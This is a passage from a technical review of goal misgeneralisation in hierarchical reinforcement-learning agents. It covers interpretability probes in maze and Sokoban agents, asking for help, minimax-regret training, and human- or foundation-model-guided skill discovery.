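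The pictures could also help locate a fault. If the worker went to the bare end wall when the picture showed a coin, the fault would be in the worker, but if the picture showed the wall, that would point to the manager's choice of subgoal. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to investigate failures afterwards or sometimes to intervene. But an episode of 3,000 steps produces 375 subgoals, so continuous monitoring would probably have to be automatic.

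A picture shows a whole scene without marking which part matters. If it contains a coin beside a wall, either could be the target. Hafner and colleagues propose masks that would limit a subgoal to its relevant parts, but they leave this to future work. A still image also cannot show some properties, such as speed. When Director trained a simulated figure to walk, the subgoals probably included a high forward speed. In a new environment, a decoder trained on old images might also draw an unfamiliar subgoal as something familiar, although this is an inference.

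### Finding the cheese inside a maze agent

Most agents have no such display, so researchers have to look for goals in the network's activations. This would be easier if people could read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies, which choose an action through a series of simple tests on the observation, and uses one in a case study on detecting goal misgeneralisation. In the case study's training environment, the goal is always in the top right corner. If a tree never checked where the goal was, a reader could spot the problem before running any new levels. Wayfarer and most other recent option-discovery agents use neural networks, which nobody can read in this way.

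In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while predictions based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the split were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for walking distance. It therefore had no single goal, and a test in only one kind of maze could have missed its pursuit of either the cheese or the corner.

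About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. To see whether the mouse used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network could often send the mouse towards a chosen part of the maze.

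Even so, the mouse often walked past the cheese, so finding the intended goal inside an agent doesn't prove that the agent will pursue it. Mini and colleagues also couldn't redirect the mouse to every location. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

Similar edits could test an option. If changing the represented position of the coin redirects the option, the option is probably following the coin. But the researchers found the channels by looking for activity that matched the cheese. A subgoal that doesn't correspond to a visible object would be much easier to overlook.

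### Reading plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play without a built-in planning procedure. They guessed that, for each square, the network predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Linear probes on the network's activations predicted both directions much better than probes given only the board.

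The researchers then used the probes to change the plan. They added vectors from the probes to the activations in 200 designed levels of each type, to make the network choose a longer route. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for vectors from random probes. The network therefore uses these plans to choose its moves. When the researchers made the player wait five steps at the start, the plans became more accurate before it moved. In a similar agent with a proxy goal, researchers might see a plan leading to the wrong place in time to stop the agent.

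Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read such plans. In a network of the same design, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 plan channels chosen at random. Editing the movement channels produced the intended change of action in 88.1 per cent of cases. The main results also held in four other networks.

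However, the researchers could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. These belong to the group of 37 whose erasure still had some effect, so they may be relevant. Researchers could disable such a channel in an option-discovery agent and see whether the task return or a proxy return changes. This might show that the channel matters, but not where it would lead the agent next.

Sokoban also suits these methods unusually well, because each square of the board matches a position in the network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way. An option that has only learned which action is best in each state may have no plan for these methods to detect.

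Even with access to activations, researchers still need levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. A probe trained to detect "heading for the coin" in levels where the coin is always beside the wall could just as well be detecting "heading for the wall". Kobayashi and colleagues had an advantage when they used probes to identify subgoals, because the coloured cells moved in every episode. Researchers can train a probe on levels that the agent never trained on, but they first have to know which possible goals to separate.

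### Asking for help

Researchers can test only for the situations they think of, so an agent might also need to recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. Their agent, trained on the original levels, could let an expert agent that had trained with coins in random places control a step. They tested five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action. Asking for help when uncertainty was high always worked better than getting no help, but the agent mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin.

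Asking the expert for help at random moments worked considerably better for the same number of requests, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did only as well as asking at random. An agent with a proxy goal can be quite certain of its next action, so uncertainty is a poor warning of this failure.

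To see how much better a warning could be, the researchers trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than random asking. The system given the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. This second system had learned to ask in useful places but apparently could not detect the coin.

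A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again surprisingly strong. Among systems trained directly on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better than those that had only the agent's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments. In the study's version of CoinRun, however, the levels changed in difficulty but not in where the coin was placed, so the result is better evidence about recognising a lack of skill than about recognising a proxy goal.

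Options could make these warnings come later. If an agent checks its uncertainty only when it chooses an option, it cannot ask for help during a long run to the end wall. A separate monitor could check every step. Agents that plan with models of their options could also compare the reward each model predicted with the reward they received. In CoinRun, the missing 10 points would show that something had changed and which option's prediction had failed, but only after the agent had reached the wall.

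Some planning agents can also check whether a proposed subgoal is possible. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents tend to trust subgoals generated by their own models, including unreachable ones. Adding a learned evaluator that rejects such subgoals significantly improved several kinds of agent. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) warns that poor training can make the evaluator accept impossible subgoals, and that more training of the same kind will not fix this. Even a perfect evaluator would miss many proxy goals. After the coin had moved, it could reject "touch the coin at the end wall", but it would accept "stand at the end wall", which the agent can still do.

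## Preventing the failure through training and guided discovery

A tester has to think of a proxy goal before building a level that exposes it. Training could automate part of this work by selecting the levels where the agent does worst. Designers can also use people's judgements or a large pretrained model to influence which options the agent discovers.

### Regret and the worst case

Regret is the task return that a policy misses in a level, compared with the best policy for that level:

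$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In the door-and-exit example, an agent that always heads for the exit's original position has a regret of 0 in the original levels and 0.903 in levels where the exit is on the other side. If 1 per cent of training levels have the moved exit, the agent's average regret is about 0.009, but its worst-case regret is still 0.903.

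Ordinary training maximises average return, which amounts to minimising average regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this permits goal misgeneralisation when levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough, because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses very little return on average.

Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. For each policy $\pi$, an adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that makes its regret as high as possible:

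$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

According to a second theorem in the same paper, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible task return in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof takes three steps:

1. A policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
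2. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum leaves a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret.

The proof doesn't depend on a particular proxy, so designers don't need to know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy is an approximate minimax regret policy if it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every mix of levels.

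Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest favours unsolvable levels, which teach the agent nothing. When the researchers tried this in a maze game, unsolvable levels made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of the usual training levels. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret does not favour it.

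### What the guarantee depends on

The adversary must be able to find the bad levels. If the regret of the levels it picks is up to $\eta$ below the worst case, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. For an adversary that never moves the exit in the door example, $\eta$ could be 0.903, which leaves almost no guarantee.

The task reward must also be correct in those unusual levels. This is easy to arrange when the task is to reach a coin or an exit, but for a vaguer task, the designer may never have considered what should count as success in the situations the adversary finds.

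Finally, the proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose the exit is three steps to the left in one level and three steps to the right in another, and the agent cannot see it until it arrives. If the agent guesses wrong, it needs nine steps instead of three, so its return falls from 0.903 to $0.95^8 \approx 0.663$. Choosing a side at random minimises its worst-case regret, which is then about 0.12 on average. Reducing regret in other levels below 0.12 would not improve the worst case, so a proxy that causes less regret than that could survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such environments and mention a refinement of the objective that could restore the incentive to reduce regret in those other levels.

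### Three maze games

To test the theory, the researchers built three games in which a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 maze. Each game had one generator for ordinary levels and another that produced mostly distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, included 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

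| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomisation, which draws every level from the same fixed mix. When the share of distinguishing levels was below the figure in the last column, agents trained this way still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2 per cent distinguishing levels in CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the game. Training for longer helped slightly. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising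 after 200 million steps.

The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay samples levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, so a single distinguishing level can produce many similar ones.

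In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret values, remained robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested. The researchers could calculate exact regret because the mazes are small. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. The agents made the same number of learning steps with each method, but the regret-based runs took nearly twice as long because they also had to evaluate candidate levels.

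The guarantee did not fully hold in practice. When the researchers tested 122 cheese positions in one maze, some agents reliably did badly at certain positions. The main version of ACCEL also could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had no distinguishing levels to train on when the training mix contained none. A version that could move the cheese prevented misgeneralisation even then. The designers therefore had to let the editor move the cheese, though they didn't have to identify the proxy.

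### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

In most games, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it. The practical estimator in these experiments took the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level and subtracted the agent's current average return. This works only if the agent sometimes does much better than usual.

In Keys and Chests it often didn't. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest every time. Its estimated regret is $1 - 1 = 0$, although its true regret is close to 2 (ignoring discounting). In an ordinary level with three keys, the agent might usually open two chests but have opened three once. The estimated regret there is 1, so the adversary keeps the ordinary level and discards the ten-key level, which would have exposed the proxy.

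Distinguishing levels in this game have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return in them by luck. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomisation, and its copying and editing of levels seems only to have spread the adversary's mistakes. It did well with exact regret, but to calculate this the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level, which would be impractical in a larger game.

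### What changes when the agent has options

These experiments used flat agents, so the consequences for options can only be inferred from the method. First, the adversary should measure regret on the task reward. If it measured regret on an option's intrinsic reward, it would select levels where the option fails to reach its subgoal. Training on those levels would make an option for reaching the end wall better at reaching the wall, but would not correct the subgoal.

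A limited set of options also makes regret harder to define. Suppose the agent in the door example can choose only between going to the door and going from the door to the old exit. In a level where the exit has moved, every policy available to it earns 0. Its regret is therefore 0 when measured against the best of these policies, and the adversary would not favour this level. If regret is measured against the best possible behaviour instead, it is 0.903, and no choice between the two options can reduce it. The adversary would then keep choosing this level, although the policy over options can learn nothing from it, and the worst-case objective would allow large losses in other levels. Calculating both regrets would at least show that the agent lacks an option it needs.

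Wayfarer can also take single actions, so its options don't limit the best return it could achieve. But they can bias exploration so that the estimator never receives that return. In the corridor version of the door example, adding the door option cut the chance of finding the exit first from 77 per cent to less than 6 per cent. With the option, the agent has a 56 per cent chance of not finding the exit in ten attempts, compared with less than one in a million without it. If the agent doesn't find the exit, its highest return so far and its estimated regret would both be 0, and the adversary would probably discard the level.

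One solution would be to have a separate agent estimate the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate policy network to improve the estimates in general. For an agent with options, this second network should probably use only single actions, so that it doesn't share the agent's bias.

Even a perfect adversary would correct only the parts of the agent trained on the task reward. If an option's intrinsic reward depends on the wall, the agent can improve only by choosing that option less often.

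### Steering discovery with human feedback

People could instead influence the intrinsic reward. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* presents HaSD, which shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. A network learns a reward $\hat r$ that predicts the answers. If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total for clip $\sigma$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

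$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma_2)}}.$$

Each skill then trains on the sum of two rewards:

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z + a\,\hat r(s, \text{action}).$$

The first term, which METRA also uses, rewards diversity. The weight $a$ sets how much diversity the agent gives up to satisfy the person. One version of HaSD takes this weight as an input, so users can change the balance later without giving more feedback.

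In a two-dimensional navigation task, HaSD's skills avoided hazardous areas and still covered the safe ones well. A comparison method with access to the true reward was also well aligned, but it covered less of the room. Most of the preferences in the HaSD experiments came from a simulated person, whose answers the researchers calculated from a known reward.

Comparing pairs of clips becomes inefficient when a person wants an agent to learn several different behaviours. If these are running, jumping and kicking, a preference for one running clip over another gives no information about kicking. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, published in April 2026, the person instead labels each clip as one of the wanted types of behaviour or as irrelevant. The researchers prove that a comparison's chance of being informative about a wanted type falls in proportion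 to the number of types, while a label's chance does not.

Their method assigns each skill to one of the wanted types and trains a network to predict the labels. Each skill receives rewards for exploration and diversity, plus the logarithm of the predicted probability of its assigned type. A skill assigned to running loses about 0.1 if the network gives running a probability of 90 per cent, but 2.3 if the probability is 10 per cent. Dividing the skills among the types in advance prevents all the skills from settling on the easiest type.

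The researchers tested this in a circular room where the desired behaviours were travelling to each of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors. HaSD's coverage became much worse once there were four or more sectors, while the labelling method covered them fairly evenly. On four simulated robots, the labelled skills generally did better than those of earlier methods after fine-tuning on specific tasks, though the advantage over HaSD was less certain without fine-tuning.

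A simulated person supplied the labels in these comparisons too. In the one experiment with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills closely matched those from simulated labels. This suggests the effort is manageable, but the labellers knew the task and the method well.

For goal misgeneralisation, the choice of clips probably matters more than the form of the feedback. Like the task reward, human feedback can correct a proxy goal only if the agent's experience includes some distinguishing levels, such as clips with the coin away from the end wall. In the robot experiments, the wanted behaviours were also the test tasks, so the results show that labels can steer an agent towards known tasks, but not whether the skills keep the same targets in a new environment.

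### Guidance from foundation models

A large pretrained model can judge far more of the agent's behaviour than a person can. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, presented FoG, which multiplies METRA's reward by a score for the state the agent reaches:

$$r = f(s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z.$$

The score $f$ is 1 for desirable states and usually 0 for undesirable ones. When the agent receives its position and joint angles as numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short program that calculates the score. When the agent receives images, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, determines which of two descriptions, such as "flips over" or "stands normally", fits the image better.

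On a simulated two-legged cheetah trained from images, METRA's skills flipped the robot over in more than 70 per cent of episodes. FoG's skills covered a similar range of positions and rarely flipped it. FoG could also follow instructions that are hard to write as a formula. When it was told to produce "twisted" behaviour in a humanoid, ten people comparing videos picked FoG's as the more twisted 90 per cent of the time.

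The balance was sometimes hard to get right. A four-legged robot with a score of 0 for flipping stayed close to where it started, but when the researchers raised that score to 0.1, it explored more and stopped flipping. When they wanted the cheetah to avoid both flipping and the area on the right, it avoided only flipping. Random errors in the score also led to more flipping.

A score of 0 removes the reward for entering a hazard but does not penalise it. Suppose a robot can take five steps on safe ground, then three through a hazard and ten more on safe ground, and each safe step away from the start earns 1. Stopping at the edge of the hazard earns 5, while crossing it earns 15. A robot trained with this formula could therefore learn to walk through a hazard to reach the space beyond. Yang and colleagues did not report this case, but they note that scoring individual states may not capture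 whether a whole course of behaviour is acceptable.

Their comparison with an earlier method, DoDont, comes closest to showing that guided discovery can itself learn a proxy. DoDont trains a classifier on videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour and uses its output to reward the skills. The researchers gave it eight videos per task and trained the classifier until it was more than 97 per cent accurate. But the classifier had learned to use the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture, so it gave high scores to flips that were not in its training videos. The resulting skills flipped the robot in more than 35 per cent of episodes.

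This is a measured case of a learned reward following a feature that only happened to accompany the intended one. It isn't a full demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, because the error affected the reward during training and nobody moved a trained agent to a new environment. But it shows that high accuracy on the training videos is not enough. DoDont's own experiments had avoided the problem by showing the classifier a floor without colours.

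FoG could have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues marked part of the ground as hazardous by describing its colour, since the images contained no other sign of direction. If someone repainted the floor, the score would presumably depend on the colour rather than the danger. A hand-written rule based on the robot's position did better than FoG at avoiding these areas, so a foundation model is most useful when designers can describe what they want but can't easily program it.

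### Asking users about subgoals

Sometimes an agent fails because the user has left part of the goal unsaid. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to a museum. The tourist assumes that every route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, and would like to see both. An agent that knows about the metro might suggest it, and the tourist would miss them.

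The method looks for bottlenecks in the user's likely picture of the world, since people have little reason to mention places they think are unavoidable. To test a state, the planner might subtract 2 for passing through it and add 1 for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, it avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The planner then works out which bottlenecks it can visit on the way to the goal and tries to ask as few questions as possible. It first asks about the bottlenecks it cannot visit under any plan.

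In mazes of 8 × 8 cells, the agent needed an average of 3.2 questions with this method, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room world of the same size, the method saved no questions. The calculations took about five minutes, even for these small worlds. In a study with 54 people, 68.5 per cent preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to one that asked about everything.

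This is a planning method and does not discover options, but bottleneck-based discovery already produces a similar list of candidates. An agent trained on CoinRun could ask whether the user wants it to reach the end wall even if the coin is elsewhere. An answer of "no" would identify reaching the wall as a proxy. Wayfarer's features have no names, so asking about one would be harder, and an agent with 200 options would need to be very selective about its questions.

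The method assumes that people answer truthfully and accurately. In the user study, participants' answers matched the best plan only 68.1 per cent of the time, and on questions about loading coffee beans almost everyone's answer differed from that plan. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that people's expectations differ from the agent's plans, which is why the agent asks them. The mismatch could also mean that people misunderstand what the agent can do. In that case, an agent that treats each answer as certain could adopt a subgoal the user doesn't want.

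### Avoiding hazards and pursuing the right goal

A hierarchical agent can also learn to prefer safe subgoals. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, presented ITES, in which a high-level policy picks nearby subgoals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. A cost model learns to predict the probability $C$ that a subgoal is safe. In simplified form, the high-level policy minimises

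$$L = -Q + b_1 L_{\text{near}} - b_2\,C + \lambda\,Q_{\text{cost}},$$

where $Q$ is the expected task return, $L_{\text{near}}$ penalises subgoals that are too far away, and $Q_{\text{cost}}$ is the expected cost of hazards for the rest of the episode. The weight $\lambda$ rises while that expected cost is above a chosen limit. The cost model therefore steers the policy away from unsafe subgoals, but it does not reject them outright.

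The cost model alone could favour a subgoal that was safe but hard for the low-level policy to reach because it lay behind an obstacle, so the researchers added $Q_{\text{cost}}$. The agent can also break the rules on the way to a safe subgoal, for example by moving too fast. The low-level policy therefore uses a learned model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead and favours actions that lead to safe states.

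In one test, a four-legged robot had to walk around a C-shaped maze. It received a penalty of 1 for each step too close to a wall, and the total penalty was limited to 25 per episode.

| Method | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| ITES | 0.88 | 15.2 |
| SafeDreamer (flat) | 0 | 13.0 |
| CUP (flat) | 0 | 6.8 |
| FOCOPS (flat) | 0 | 19.4 |
| TD3L/R (flat, with easier intermediate goals) | 0.38 | 83.6 |

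ITES was the only one of these methods to succeed often and stay within the limit. Three of the flat agents kept their costs low mainly by standing still. This is obvious because Gorbov and colleagues report the success rate alongside the cost. Two of those agents would have ranked above ITES on cost alone.

An agent with a proxy goal could also have a perfect safety record. In CoinRun, for example, it could run to the end wall without meeting any hazard and still miss the coin. FoG's tests on flipping and forbidden areas, HaSD's navigation test and the costs in ITES all measure whether the agent avoids something harmful. The success rate in ITES measures progress on the task, but the levels weren't designed to separate the task from a proxy. Reward-respecting subtasks have the same limitation, since they discourage routes that lose reward more than they discourage pointless destinations.

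Hazard avoidance still limits the damage an agent can do while pursuing the wrong goal, but someone has to specify the hazards. ITES, for example, learns to predict costs that the environment provides, and its designers also have to choose by hand which parts of the state can serve as a subgoal.

It may be possible to combine regret-based training with human feedback. The adversary could find levels where the agent seems to do badly, and people could label clips from those levels, including ones where the designer's reward is unclear. But if the adversary calculated regret using a reward learned from earlier feedback, it could miss the most important levels. If the learned reward is for reaching the wall instead of the coin, an agent at the wall gets the maximum reward wherever the coin is, so its estimated regret is zero. People would still have to see some levels that the adversary had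 not chosen, with objects moved at random.
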